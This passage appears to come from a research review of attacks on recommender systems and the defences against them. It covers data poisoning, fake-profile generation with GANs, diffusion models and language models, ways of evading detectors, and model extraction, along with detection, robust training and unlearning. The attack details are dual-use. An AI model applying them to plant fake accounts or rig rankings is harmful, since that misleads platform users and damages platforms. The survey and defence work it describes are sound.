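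Xie and colleagues add it to several existing attacks, including RevAdv, which comes from *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*. In the table, the surrogate is WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation. BPR learns from pairs of items, and the other three victims are graph recommenders. Each figure is the share of MovieLens-1M users with at least one of five target films in their top 20, with fake users equal to 1% of the real ones:

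| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same as the surrogate) | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

RevAdv gained 1.3 points on its own surrogate, WRMF, but only 0.4 on BPR. SharpAP more than tripled the gain on BPR and tripled it on LightGCN, but added much less on WRMF. This supports the idea that the original profiles were too closely fitted to the surrogate. SimGCL is a partial exception, because plain RevAdv did better on it than on WRMF relative to SimGCL's low starting point.

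Using the victim's architecture for the surrogate didn't always help. When Xie and colleagues attacked LightGCN, plain RevAdv reached 5.3% of users with LightGCN as the surrogate and 4.9% with WRMF. With SharpAP, the LightGCN surrogate reached 6.1% and WRMF reached 6.4%.

Xie and colleagues also offer a proof that the method limits how badly an attack can transfer, but their experiments are better evidence. The proof assumes that the victim's parameters lie within a small distance of the surrogate's, which is hard to justify. In matrix factorisation, rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, so two models that behave identically can have parameters that are far apart.

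The effects are still modest. Targets chosen from the less popular 80% of films reached only 0.5% of WRMF's users even with SharpAP, up from 0.3% without an attack.

Xie and colleagues' attacker doesn't extract anything, because they assume it already has all the real interaction data. They say attackers can obtain such data through open interfaces or by collecting public profiles. Zhang and Chen (2024) disagree in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, pointing out that visitors to services such as YouTube can't see other people's histories, and that a shopper's public reviews don't reveal everything that person has bought.

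The four studies of attacks therefore give the attacker very different starting points:

| Study | Victim's architecture | What the attacker can query | Real users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Known in the main test, but not in a further one | Any invented history | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Reverse Attack* | Unknown | Public pages, or lists shown to the attacker's accounts | None |
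| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Apparently known | Any invented history | Records of items chosen together |
| Xie and colleagues | Unknown | Nothing | All of it |

### Which comes first, the copy or the poison

In the experiments by Yue and colleagues and in *Reverse Attack*, the attacker finishes copying the recommender before injecting any fake profiles, although Nguyen and colleagues call replication an impact of poisoning.

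Copying a recommender can itself add false data to its training set. *Reverse Attack* had to rate films on MovieLens to get recommendations, and a platform that trains on those ratings would learn from them. On MovieLens-1M, Yue and colleagues used 5,000 histories for copying but only 60 fake profiles for the poisoning that followed. If each history needed its own account, the attacker would hold 45% of all accounts, alongside 6,040 real ones.

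In that situation, trying to copy the recommender might alter it more than the planned attack would, and the platform would be much more likely to notice. But poisoning would then be a side effect of copying, which is the reverse of the survey's claim.

Poisoning might also make a recommender easier to copy. An attacker could inject profiles designed to reveal how the model responds, then query it again after it retrains. None of these studies tests this. A fair test would send the same number of queries to a clean system, a poisoned one and one that had received harmless profiles, then compare the resulting copies. The results would support calling replication an impact of poisoning only if the copy of the poisoned system matched its original more closely than either of the other copies matched its own.

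### What a rival would still need

Nguyen and colleagues rank replication as the more severe harm. The best argument for this is that a new service has few users and so can't learn much about their tastes, but a copy would let it use what an established competitor has learned from millions of people. The copy would need to be accurate, but it would hardly matter whether it agreed with the original, because customers don't care whether their recommendations match another company's. The copies made by Yue and colleagues kept most of the original's accuracy.

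A copied recommender only ranks items. A copy trained on MovieLens can rank 3,416 films for a user whose history is known, but a film service also needs customers whose histories it can record and the right to show the films. If its catalogue contains only half of the films, many of the copy's top recommendations will be for films it can't offer.

The copy also has no vector for products added after the copying ends, and its owner must keep querying the original or gather fresh data to keep up with changing tastes. A competitor with enough users to supply that data could train its own recommender and would need the copy less and less.

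To measure the commercial threat, an experimenter could start two small services with the same catalogue, give one a copied recommender and let the other learn only from its own customers. The experimenter would then measure how many more customers the first service kept and how long its lead lasted. None of the four attack studies includes anything like this.

A platform could still suffer a loss without facing a rival, since it may have spent years developing a model it wants to keep secret. That is a reason to protect recommenders from extraction, but it is not evidence that copying does more harm than manipulated recommendations.

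### Making the lists harder to learn from

Zhang and Chen describe their method, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), as the first defence against extraction designed for recommenders. The platform trains its recommender alongside a "student" that simulates the attacker's surrogate. The recommender learns to give useful recommendations while making its lists hard for the student to learn from.

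This requires working out which changes to a list would increase the student's loss. An item is either in third place or it isn't, so there is no slight change to measure. Zhang and Chen therefore write each list as a table with a row for every position and a column for every item. If item 7 is in first place, the first row has a 1 in column 7 and zeros elsewhere. They can then calculate a gradient for each cell, which estimates how much the student's loss would rise if that item took that position.

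Choosing the item with the largest gradient in every row gives the list that should confuse the student most. It would often be a terrible list for customers, and it might not even be a possible one, since the same item could come first in several rows. GRO therefore only pushes the recommender some way towards it. The full training loss is

loss = recommender's own loss + student's loss + λ × distance from the confusing list

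where λ sets the strength of the defence. The platform discards the student when training ends.

Zhang and Chen tested GRO by protecting BERT4Rec and attacking it with the method of Yue and colleagues, using 3,000 invented histories. They compared GRO with shuffling each recommendation list and with reversing it. On two MovieLens datasets, GRO kept the recommender more accurate than either alternative and left the attacker with the least accurate copy. GRO still worked when the attacker used NARM instead of BERT4Rec.

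On Steam, GRO reduced the recommender's accuracy slightly more than shuffling or reversing did. But those two defences failed, because the copies were still about as good as the protected recommender or better. GRO made the copy much worse, and Zhang and Chen consider the lost accuracy acceptable. A large platform might not, because the loss affects every customer, whether or not anyone is trying to copy its system.

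The number of queries also mattered. With 1,000 histories on MovieLens-1M, reversing the lists degraded the copy about as much as GRO did, but it damaged the recommendations much more. With 5,000 histories, GRO still protected the recommender but reversing the lists did not.

GRO needs careful tuning, since the best value of λ ranged from 0.001 to 1 across the three datasets. The attacker in these tests doesn't know about the defence, so doesn't try to correct for it. Zhang and Chen measure only the accuracy of the copy. In Yue and colleagues' tests, poisoning planned on a poor copy worked about as well as poisoning planned on the victim itself, so GRO might protect the recommender's commercial value while doing little to prevent poisoning.

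Little of the newer attack research follows this up. The 2026 framework of Zhang and colleagues is a more capable attack than the one GRO was tested against, but they tried it only on unprotected recommenders.

A platform could try to detect suspicious queries instead. Zhang and Chen expect this to be difficult because real behaviour is so irregular that it is hard to define an abnormal history. Histories that follow the victim's own recommendations would be even harder to detect. Limiting the number of requests and the length of lists is simpler and would at least slow copying.

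Watermarking can give a recommender's owner evidence of copying. The owner trains the model to give distinctive answers to certain secret queries, then checks whether a competitor's recommender gives similar answers. Zhang and Chen don't regard it as a first choice, because it can't prevent the theft. It would be most useful against a rival that offers a stolen recommender to the public, since the owner could then query it. The owner couldn't test a copy that an attacker uses privately to plan fake profiles.

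## Detection tests on data that imitate real users

A platform can look for fake profiles before it trains on the data, however the attacker planned them. Nguyen and colleagues say that some attacks escape notice by preserving "crucial data characteristics", but an attacker who preserves one characteristic of real ratings may disturb another.

### What detectors measure

The simplest features describe one account at a time. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how far an account's ratings are from each item's average, with more weight on items that have few ratings:

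RDMA = average of |rating − item's average| / number of ratings the item has

Suppose a film has four ratings that average 2 stars, and a fake account gives it a 5. The average rises to 2.6, so the fake rating is 2.4 stars above it. Dividing that by the film's five ratings gives 0.48, which is added to the account's total. If the account's other 19 ratings are each one star away from the averages of films with 400 ratings, they add only 0.0025 each. Dividing the total by the account's 20 ratings gives an RDMA of about 0.026, about ten times that of someone whose 20 ratings are all like those 19.

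Now suppose that 50 fake accounts give the film a 5. Its average rises to 4.78, and the film contributes only 0.22 / 54 = 0.004 to each fake account's total. It now contributes 0.051 to the total of someone who honestly gave it 2 stars. A detector that relied on this feature alone could catch a single fake account but miss many acting together, and it would be more likely to flag users who honestly rated the film low.

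Other features compare the parts of a profile. An attacker usually pads each fake profile with ratings of ordinary items, known as fillers. If an account gives one film 5 stars and its fillers average 3.5, the gap may suggest that the film is a target. Having far more or far fewer ratings than usual can also expose a fake account.

Detectors also compare accounts with one another. A common measure is an account's average similarity to its closest neighbours, which tends to be high when one program has generated many profiles in the same way. Graph-based detectors build a network by linking users who behave alike, then look for patterns that real users rarely form.

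Some detectors use timing. An early method that Nguyen and colleagues describe divides consecutive ratings into equal-sized windows and checks for changes in how the ratings are distributed. An item that normally gets two ratings a week and suddenly gets 50 in a day would stand out. The attacker could avoid this by adding one rating a week, but entering 50 ratings would then take nearly a year.

### Keeping each rating close to normal

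In the original attack by Li and colleagues, fake users rate films picked at random, whereas real users mostly rate popular ones. Their disguised variant starts from the mean and variance of each item's real ratings. It then gives every possible set of fake ratings a score, where a higher score means a more probable set:

score = β × attack gain − sum of (fake rating − item's mean)² / (2 × item's variance)

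The second term penalises ratings that would be unusual for the item, and β sets the weight of the attack gain relative to this penalty. Moving a fake rating from one standard deviation below an item's mean to two raises the penalty from 0.5 to 2. If β is 0.6, the move improves the score only if it adds more than 2.5 to the attack gain.

The method draws its fake ratings from this distribution in many small steps. Each step is much like one in the plain attack, except that it aims to improve this score and adds some random noise. (This hides the fake data, whereas an attacker who leaves other recommendations intact hides the attack's effects.)

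Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare the items that fake and real users had rated. For the plain attack, the p-value was below 0.05, meaning a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if both groups chose items the same way. For the disguised attack, with β at 0.6, the p-value was above 0.7. They chose 0.6 because the p-value levels off there and attack performance does not fall significantly.

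A p-value above 0.7 means only that the test found no clear difference, and Li and colleagues call the result "inconclusive". The test also covered only which items the fake users rated, and the method's last step may make the ratings themselves detectable. Because each fake user can rate only a limited number of items, the attacker keeps the ratings furthest from the middle of the scale and discards the rest. The finished profiles should therefore contain unusually few ratings near the middle, and a detector could check for this by counting them.

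### Ratings that belong together

The disguise also treats each item separately. Suppose people who like a certain film nearly always like its sequel, so the correlation between the two films' ratings might be 0.9. An attacker who draws the two fake ratings independently could match the mean and variance of each film's ratings exactly, but the correlation between the fake ratings would be 0.

The difference between the two ratings exposes this. Its variance is

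1 + 1 − 2 × correlation

which is 0.2 for real users and 2.0 for the fakes. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, only 2.5% of real users rate the two films more than one unit apart, compared with 48% of fake users.

One pair of films is too little evidence to flag an account, but with ten unrelated pairs like this, a detector could flag every account with a gap of more than one unit in at least three of them. It would catch about 93% of the fakes and wrongly flag about 0.2% of real users. Correlations of 0.9 are probably uncommon, and few people will have rated both films in ten suitable pairs, so a real detector would have to combine many weaker signs. Li and colleagues suggest this kind of defence themselves, noting that optimising fake data for an attack may change its correlations and that a platform could watch for such changes.

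### Copying real users

The easiest way to get the correlations right is to copy them from a real person. Lin and colleagues do this with AUSH, which they introduce in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020). It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks with opposing aims. The generator produces fakes, the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. AUSH builds a fake profile like this:

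1. Choose a real user with plenty of ratings as a template, and copy a sample of that person's ratings to use as fillers.
2. Have the generator predict how this person would rate a few selected items, such as popular films in the same genre as the target.
3. Add the highest possible rating for the target.

The generator learns to fool the discriminator and to reproduce the template users' ratings of the selected items. It also learns to rate those items highly, so that the target item reaches people who like them.

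Lin and colleagues compared AUSH with six other attacks on MovieLens-100k. The average attack gives each filler a rating close to that item's average, the random attack gives fillers ratings close to the overall average, and the segment attack gives selected items the highest rating and fillers the lowest. DCGAN and WGAN are general-purpose adversarial networks. The distance in the table is the gap between the distributions of real and fake users' ratings for each film, including the share who didn't rate it, averaged over all the films. The hit rate is for a recommender based on an autoencoder, a type of neural network, with 50 fake profiles.

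| Attack | Distance from real ratings | Target's hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 0.012 | 16.8% |
| Average | 0.055 | 10.7% |
| Random | 0.057 | 9.1% |
| Bandwagon | 0.058 | 3.9% |
| Segment | 0.080 | 3.1% |
| DCGAN | 0.113 | 0.0% |
| WGAN | 0.116 | 0.0% |

The two general-purpose networks produced less realistic ratings than the random attack, so adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee realism. AUSH's distance is low partly because most of its ratings are copies of real ones. The distance is also measured one film at a time, so ratings drawn independently from the right distribution for each film would score just as well.

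Lin and colleagues then ran an unsupervised detector, which looks for unusual accounts without learning from labelled examples. Its precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) and recall (the share of fake accounts it flags) were lowest for AUSH and for a version of AUSH trained only to reproduce the template users' ratings. The simpler version was less consistent across the ten target films. Most of the disguise seems to come from copying real users, and the adversarial network seems to make it more reliable. Lin and colleagues write that AUSH evades both supervised and unsupervised detectors, but they report results only for this unsupervised one.

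The adversarial network also lowered the hit rate, from 18.5% with only the other two training aims to 16.8% with all three. This suggests attackers might lose roughly a tenth of their hit rate in exchange for better camouflage. AUSH was not always the strongest attack. On Amazon's automotive products, against another autoencoder, it put randomly chosen targets in only 0.5% of users' top tens, compared with 21.7% for the segment attack.

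On MovieLens-100k, each fake profile has 94 ratings, 90 of them copied exactly from one real user. Two people would almost never give identical ratings to 90 films, so a platform might catch these profiles by searching for near-duplicates. The usual similarity feature could miss them because it averages over several neighbours, only one of whom is the copied user. On the automotive products, a profile copies only four ratings, which would be much less conspicuous.

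### Learning to write the whole profile

Later attacks generate more of the fake profile. Nguyen and colleagues describe TrialAttack (2021) as using "triple adversarial learning" to create fake users with different intents, whose ratings imitate the natural distribution of real users' ratings. The different intents should help the fake users evade detectors that look for groups of similar accounts.

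Lin and colleagues followed AUSH with Leg-UP, in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022). Leg-UP still starts from real users, but it passes their ratings through a network rather than copying them. The network estimates how much each fake user should like each item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the generator converts these estimates into stars using cut-offs learned separately for each fake user. AUSH used the same cut-offs for everyone, so a preference of 0.85 always became 5 stars, whereas in Leg-UP it might become 4 for a stricter user.

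Leg-UP also trains a surrogate recommender on the real and fake data together. The generator tries to reduce a loss that combines the attack with the disguise:

loss = log(1 − D) − log(target's share)

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the fake profile is real. The target's share is e raised to the target's score in the surrogate, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all items. The loss falls when the profile looks more real or when the target's score rises relative to other items' scores. The full version averages the first term over fake users and sums the second over real ones. The discriminator's input includes which items a user left unrated as well as the ratings, so it can penalise unlikely combinations of items.

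Leg-UP was the most effective attack in 30 of 42 combinations of dataset and recommender, and the segment attack was best in 8. But a fake profile with realistic ratings can still be unrealistic in other ways. On Yelp, Lin and colleagues gave each fake user 5 ratings, while the 2,762 real users averaged about 43 each (119,237 in total). A detector that only counted ratings might therefore pick out many of the fakes.

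AUSH and Leg-UP work with a table of ratings without dates. An attacker still has to decide when to create the accounts and enter the ratings, and tests on such a table can't measure how well the timing would hide the attack.

### Diffusion models and language models

*Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and Yuan, 2025) introduces DLDA, which creates fake profiles with a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. DLDA works on vectors that already represent relationships between users and items, and the attacker can control how strongly each profile promotes the target. An extra training term makes the fake users more varied, which should make them harder to detect by their similarity to one another. Qiao and colleagues call the fake users "indistinguishable",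 but no experiment can establish that for every possible detector.

*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes simulating users with a large language model, for attackers who know little about the system. The profiles still consist of a target, selected items and fillers. But the model's training text presumably contains information about which films the same people tend to like, so the profiles may reproduce some of the correlations between real users' ratings without the model being given any ratings. The model could also write a review for each rating, which would give the platform more to check. Reviews from one model might share phrases, and the platform could use its own language model to look for reviews that don't fit the rest of an account.

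Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, extend Leg-UP to recommenders that use side features, meaning information beyond the ratings. They report strong attacks that remain stealthy. The extension closes a gap that a defender could have used. A generator that has learned only from ratings might produce fake users whose ratings are believable but don't fit their attributes, and Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2019 detector that considers both.

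### The rating an attacker has to include

An attack that promotes a product directly has to include a rating for it, however realistic the fake profiles are. In one set of AUSH's tests on MovieLens-100k, the targets were obscure films with at most one rating each, and the attack gave each film 50 top ratings. Some of the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues review look for suspicious items instead of suspicious users, and these would easily detect such a jump even if every profile looked ordinary. Detection would be harder if the target were a new release, since a film that suddenly becomes popular also gets a burst of high ratings.

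An attacker also cannot imitate real data perfectly and still change the system's predictions. If fake profiles followed the same joint distribution as real ones, including the ratings for the target, adding them would be like adding more real users, and the predictions would stay the same apart from chance variation. The necessary difference can be tiny in each profile, perhaps one rating out of 94, but it has to add up across the profiles, and a detector that examines many accounts together can look for the combined difference.

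In principle, a poisoning attack cannot be both perfectly unnoticeable and reliably effective. In practice, the platform may not have enough data to tell fake users from real ones, or may not know which differences to look for.

### Detectors that know the attack

Supervised detectors learn from profiles labelled as real or fake. Nguyen and colleagues trace them back to 2005, when researchers first treated detection as a classification problem, using deviation from average ratings and similarity to neighbours. Later detectors combined more features, and one from 2020 learned its own features from the raw ratings. Labelling profiles takes a lot of work, so semi-supervised detectors start with a few labelled profiles and improve using unlabelled ones. Unsupervised detectors need no labels but rely on assumptions about fake profiles, for example that they resemble one another.

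Detectors seem to work much better when they are trained on examples of the attack they face. Fang and colleagues' classifier, which was trained this way, removed about four-fifths of the smaller Yelp attack's effect, while a standard detector did no better than guessing against *AlignPoison*. These results involve different attacks, datasets and recommenders, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of such training. Measuring it would require training two copies of one detector, only one of them with examples of the attack, and testing both on the same profiles that neither has seen.

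A defender's knowledge can also go out of date. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, explain that early attacks followed fixed recipes and became detectable once defenders worked them out. Adversarial training is meant to avoid such detection, but it only trains the generator to fool the attacker's own discriminator. A platform that obtained some of the finished profiles could train a new classifier on them, and the profiles could no longer adapt to evade it.

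Platforms can get such examples without waiting for a real attack. Lin and colleagues have published the code for Leg-UP, and Wang, Gao and colleagues offer ARLib, a library of 15 attacks. Anti-FakeU, a graph-based detector from 2023 that Nguyen and colleagues describe, generates its own fake users for training and so needs no labels. However, a detector trained on generated fakes may become good at finding those fakes but remain poor at finding others.

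### When fakes are rare

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when very few accounts are fake. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 500 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real users. It flags 450 fake accounts and 1,990 real ones, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts are fake.

The same detector would look much better in most experiments, because they use a higher proportion of fakes. The first row below has the same balance as the training set for Fang and colleagues' classifier, and the second has the same numbers as AUSH's attack on MovieLens-100k:

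| Accounts | Fakes caught | Real users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 fake, 800 real | 720 | 16 | 98% |
| 50 fake, 943 real | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 500 fake, 99,500 real | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |

The false-alarm rate on the large platform would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45% for half of the flagged accounts to be fake, and to about 0.05% for nine in ten to be fake.

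Running a second detector on the 2,440 flagged accounts can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 405 fakes and about 40 real users. But two detectors that look at the same ratings will often make the same mistakes, and someone with very unusual tastes might fail both. A second check based on something else, such as timing, would probably be more useful.

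The harm from false alarms depends on what the platform does with the accounts it flags. Banning 1,990 honest customers would be a serious mistake. But if the platform only leaves the flagged accounts out of the training data, it removes 90% of the fakes and loses just 2% of its honest users' data, which may be worthwhile to protect the recommender.

The trade-off is worse for the people whose ratings the platform ignores, especially if most of them share a minority taste. Real behaviour also changes with seasons and trends, which Nguyen and colleagues call concept drift. If a detector's false-alarm rate doubled to 4% each December because people were buying presents for others, the platform would flag 3,980 real users and lose their ratings just when tastes were changing.

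### Training on data that may contain fakes

Wang and colleagues divide defences into those that filter out suspicious data and those that make training more robust. With robust training, the platform doesn't have to decide which accounts are fake.

One approach limits the influence of large errors. Ordinary matrix factorisation squares each error, so a rating that is 4 stars from the prediction counts 16 times as much as one that is 1 star away. Methods based on robust M-estimators give such outliers less weight. This should work well against a few fake 5-star ratings for a film that hundreds of people have given 1 star. It should do much less for an obscure film with one real rating and 50 fake ones, because the fake ratings would form the consensus and the real one would become the outlier.

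Nguyen and colleagues report that differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model, also makes recommenders more robust and in most cases reduces the attacker's gain. However, the limit applies to each account, so an attacker with 50 accounts can still have a large effect.

Other methods combine training with detection. GraphRfi trains a recommender and a detector together, and Anti-FakeU uses its detector's confidence in each user to set how much that user influences others. When the detector is uncertain about an account, the system can then reduce the account's influence without removing it. APT, a form of adversarial training, adds simulated fake users to the real data so that the recommender learns to resist them. These methods lack the guarantees of certified defences but don't require the same restrictive assumptions.

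An attacker can also prepare for robust training. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) presents both a defence, called Triple Cooperative Defense, and an attack that trains against it. The paper argues that existing attacks are weaker than they could be because they are usually optimised against a recommender with no defence, and it reports that its own attack is more harmful. An attack that fails against an unfamiliar defence may therefore succeed after training against it, just as a detector may improve after training on examples of an attack.

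### What the survey's map of defences can tell us

Nguyen and colleagues also map which countermeasures should work against which attacks. They conclude that many countermeasures should provide some robustness against many attacks, and that only a few are weak against specific attacks. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that conventional techniques generally fail against attacks that preserve the characteristics of real data. Elsewhere, they warn that up-to-date recommenders will have vulnerabilities with no effective countermeasure.

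The map is based on the traits of attacks and defences, such as whether a detector examines ratings and whether an attack distorts them, rather than on tests of one against the other. A missing link between a defence and an attack that defeats it may therefore only mean that nobody has tested the pair. This is likely, because 31 of the survey's 35 detection methods date from 2019 or earlier. AUSH appeared in 2020, and TrialAttack and Leg-UP came later, so none of these attacks can have been used to test those 31 methods when the methods were first published.

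Looking for typical traits of fake profiles can also mislead. A detector that looked only for long profiles, for example, would miss AUSH's, which have about as many fillers as the average real user has ratings, and Leg-UP's on Yelp, which are much shorter than average. Nguyen and colleagues say that fake profiles are usually much longer than real ones and list length as a useful sign, which is reasonable for older attacks that add many ratings to resemble as many users as possible.

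The newer results suggest a narrower claim than the survey's. Fake profiles that imitate real users can evade detectors that look for older attack methods, and *AlignPoison*'s results show that this was still possible in 2026. There is much less evidence that they can evade a detector whose designers have studied the attack, or one that also checks for copied ratings, sudden interest in one item and suspicious timing.

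## Studies of how long the effects last

Fake profiles that get past a detector stay in the platform's records and continue to influence each new version of the model. Nguyen and colleagues call availability, replication and unnoticeability "long-term" impacts, but they don't give a duration when they define them. Elsewhere, they contrast effects "over an extended period of time" with those that last a single session. By that standard, a few weeks might count as long-term.

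Wang and colleagues, whose survey introduced the ARLib library of attacks, are more doubtful that the effects last. They write that research tends to focus on immediate impacts and that the effect of poisoned data may be diluted as the recommender accumulates data and the platform updates the model. They list long-term impact among the topics that still need study.

Neither passage cites a measurement over time, and the usual experiment measures the effect only once, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. A target item's hit rate of 15% at the time of measurement might fall to 1% within a month on a busy platform, or rise to 30% on a platform where real customers like the item.

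### Repeated checks within one training run

Even a single measurement of an attack's effect depends on when training stops. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) describes random and bandwagon attacks on matrix factorisation and LightGCN, using the Gowalla data. Training ran for 300 epochs (passes through the data), with a check every 30 epochs to see which users the attack was affecting. Most users were never affected, and almost none were affected at all ten checks. Most of those affected moved in and out of the affected group several times, so a single check would have missed some of them.

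All 300 epochs use the same stored data, however, so these changes are not evidence about dilution. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (2024) has a similar limit, because all its rounds belong to one training run. Its fake users join at a chosen round and can pick new filler items in every round after that. In one test, a fake user drew on only 83 different items over the whole attack, which helps with concealment.

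To test directly whether later real ratings dilute an attack, a researcher could sort a dataset by date, inject fake profiles into the first month, and retrain the recommender as each later month of real ratings is added. The public MovieLens data would be enough, because it records when people entered their ratings. No published study seems to have reported how a target item's hit rate changes over such a series of retrainings.

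### How real ratings dilute fake ones

The earlier one-item calculation shows what to expect. Honest users each rate a film 1, two fake users each rate it −2, and the prediction is the sum of the ratings divided by their number plus one. As more honest ratings arrive, the two fake ones matter less:

| Honest ratings | Prediction without fakes | Prediction with two fakes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
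| 10 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

When the number of honest ratings, n, is large, the fall is close to 6/n, because each of the two fake ratings is three points below the honest ones. Doubling n therefore roughly halves the fall.

The calculation assumes that every user's number stays fixed at 1, that the attacker adds nothing more, and that honest people behave as they would have without the attack. In this calculation, only ratings of this film dilute the attack, so a platform could double its membership without diluting it if none of the newcomers rated the film. If the film gets one honest rating a week, going from 10 honest ratings to 100 takes 90 weeks, and a film that the system has stopped recommending may get even fewer ratings a week.

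An attacker can also maintain the effect by adding more fake ratings. To keep the fall at 0.45 when there are 100 honest ratings, the attacker needs about 18 fake ones instead of two. The effect depends roughly on the ratio of fake to real, as *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) also reports. In attacks on a cluster of users with similar tastes, the target item became harder to attack as the number of real users in the cluster grew relative to the number of fake ones. That supports dilution, although the study compares different mixtures of users rather than following one system as it grows.

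General machine learning research has studied continuous attacks in more depth. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) considers an attacker who watches a model learn from a stream of data and alters the data as they arrive. Because the attacker can adapt at every step, the attack is potentially more severe than a single injection, but the attacker has to plan without knowing what data will come next. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) studies the same kind of stream. Someone who has only fake accounts on a shopping site is much less powerful than an attacker who can watch the model and alter its data stream.

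### Clicks that outlast the fake accounts

In practice, people click on what they see, and their clicks become training data, whereas the dilution argument depends on real users ignoring the attack. Suppose a shop sells two products, A and B, which customers like equally and have each received 100 recorded clicks. The recommender shows each product in proportion to its recorded clicks, and customers click on one in ten recommendations they see.

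1. An attacker adds 100 fake clicks on A, which now has two-thirds of all recorded clicks.
2. The shop makes 3,000 recommendations, 2,000 of A and 1,000 of B. Customers click on A 200 times and on B 100 times.
3. The shop discovers the fake accounts and deletes every fake click.
4. A now has 300 real clicks and B has 200, so the shop recommends A 60% of the time instead of 50%.

A keeps its lead after the fake data are gone. New clicks split 60 to 40, so A's share stays at 60% on average, however long the shop waits. If the shop had made another 3,000 recommendations before finding the accounts, A's share would have been 62.5%.

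Small changes to the example would make A's lead grow or shrink. If the shop recommended only the product with the most clicks, it would always recommend A. If customers were half as likely to click on a recommendation for A as on one for B, A would get three new clicks for every four of B's, and its lead would slowly disappear. The shop could also compare each product's clicks with the number of times it showed that product. During the attack, customers clicked on 10% of the recommendations for each, which correctly suggests that the two are equally good.

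Simulations of recommenders that aren't under attack suggest that items with a lead in purchases often extend it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) generates artificial customers' purchases over time. The feedback loop between recommendations and purchases broadened what individuals bought, but with most recommenders it also concentrated overall purchases on a small set of items. An attacker who got a product into that set might benefit for a long time, though the simulation included no attack. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) warns that knowledge of these loops is still fragmented, partly because many simulations leave out periodic retraining or use only ratings. Simulations without retraining can't show how customers' new clicks affect later recommendations.

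### A simulation with both poison and feedback

*CoSimRec* (2026) appears to be the only published simulation that puts poisoning inside such a loop. Its main test attacks LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, with nine target films, six injection ratios and five random seeds. The fake profiles connect the target with popular films, as in a bandwagon attack. The table gives the average gain for each type of target, on a measure called APR-Lift:

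| Injection ratio | Obscure films | Moderately popular films | Popular films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 20% | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| 25% | 0.0353 | 0.0341 | 0.0355 |
| 30% | 0.0324 | 0.0324 | 0.0333 |

At 25%, the gain was positive for every target and seed. Profiles that contained only the target had almost no effect at any ratio, presumably because a graph recommender needs the other films to link the fake users to real ones.

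These thresholds are far above the 1% that attackers control in many experiments. If the ratio is relative to real users, 25% would mean about 1,500 fake profiles. This difference doesn't establish that feedback makes recommenders resistant, because the bandwagon attack is much cruder than the optimised attacks that succeed at 1%, and the studies measure success differently. Testing the effect of feedback would require running the same attack with and without the feedback loop.

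*CoSimRec* describes these figures as a screening result for one type of filler and one retraining schedule. The figures compare amounts of poison, so they don't show whether a gain decays after the attacker stops or remains after the fake accounts are deleted.

### Removing poison without full retraining

Deleting fake accounts from a database doesn't change a model trained on them. The obvious fix is to retrain the model from scratch without the fake data. Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026), in *ERASE*, interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. The team leaders said that deletion requests take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day. If a company retrains monthly and deletes an account just after retraining, the account's ratings could influence recommendations for nearly another month.

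Machine unlearning aims to close that gap. It adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the deleted data, and a model retrained without those data serves as the standard. Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, start from a common approximation:

new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹g

As in the influence function that Fang and colleagues use to plan attacks, g is the gradient of the training error on the deleted data, and H is the curvature of the error on all the data. The gradient measures how strongly the deleted data pull on the model, and the curvature measures how strongly the model resists that pull.

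In the one-item example with ten honest ratings, the poisoned prediction is 0.46. Each fake rating is 2.46 below it, so the two together pull with a strength of 4.92. The resistance is 13, one for each of the 12 ratings and one for the regularisation. The step is therefore 4.92 / 13 = 0.38, which raises the prediction to 0.84. Retraining would give 0.91. The step falls short because it uses the resistance of all 12 ratings when only ten will remain, and this error becomes small when the fake share is small. (The theorem in *Obliviate* has a minus sign where its own proof leads to a plus. Subtracting the step here would lower the prediction to 0.08.)

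A large recommender has too many parameters to calculate H exactly. Prakash and colleagues estimate it from statistics that the training program has already collected, and confine the change to a small add-on to the model. A second stage pushes the deleted items down the ranking while keeping predictions for some real interactions close to the original model's. They report good results with deletions of up to 20% of the data, and that the method runs up to three times as fast as strong partial-retraining methods. The second stage may suit privacy requests better than recovery from attacks, because after an attack the original model is poisoned, and staying close to its predictions could preserve some of the damage.

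### Recovery after repeated deletions

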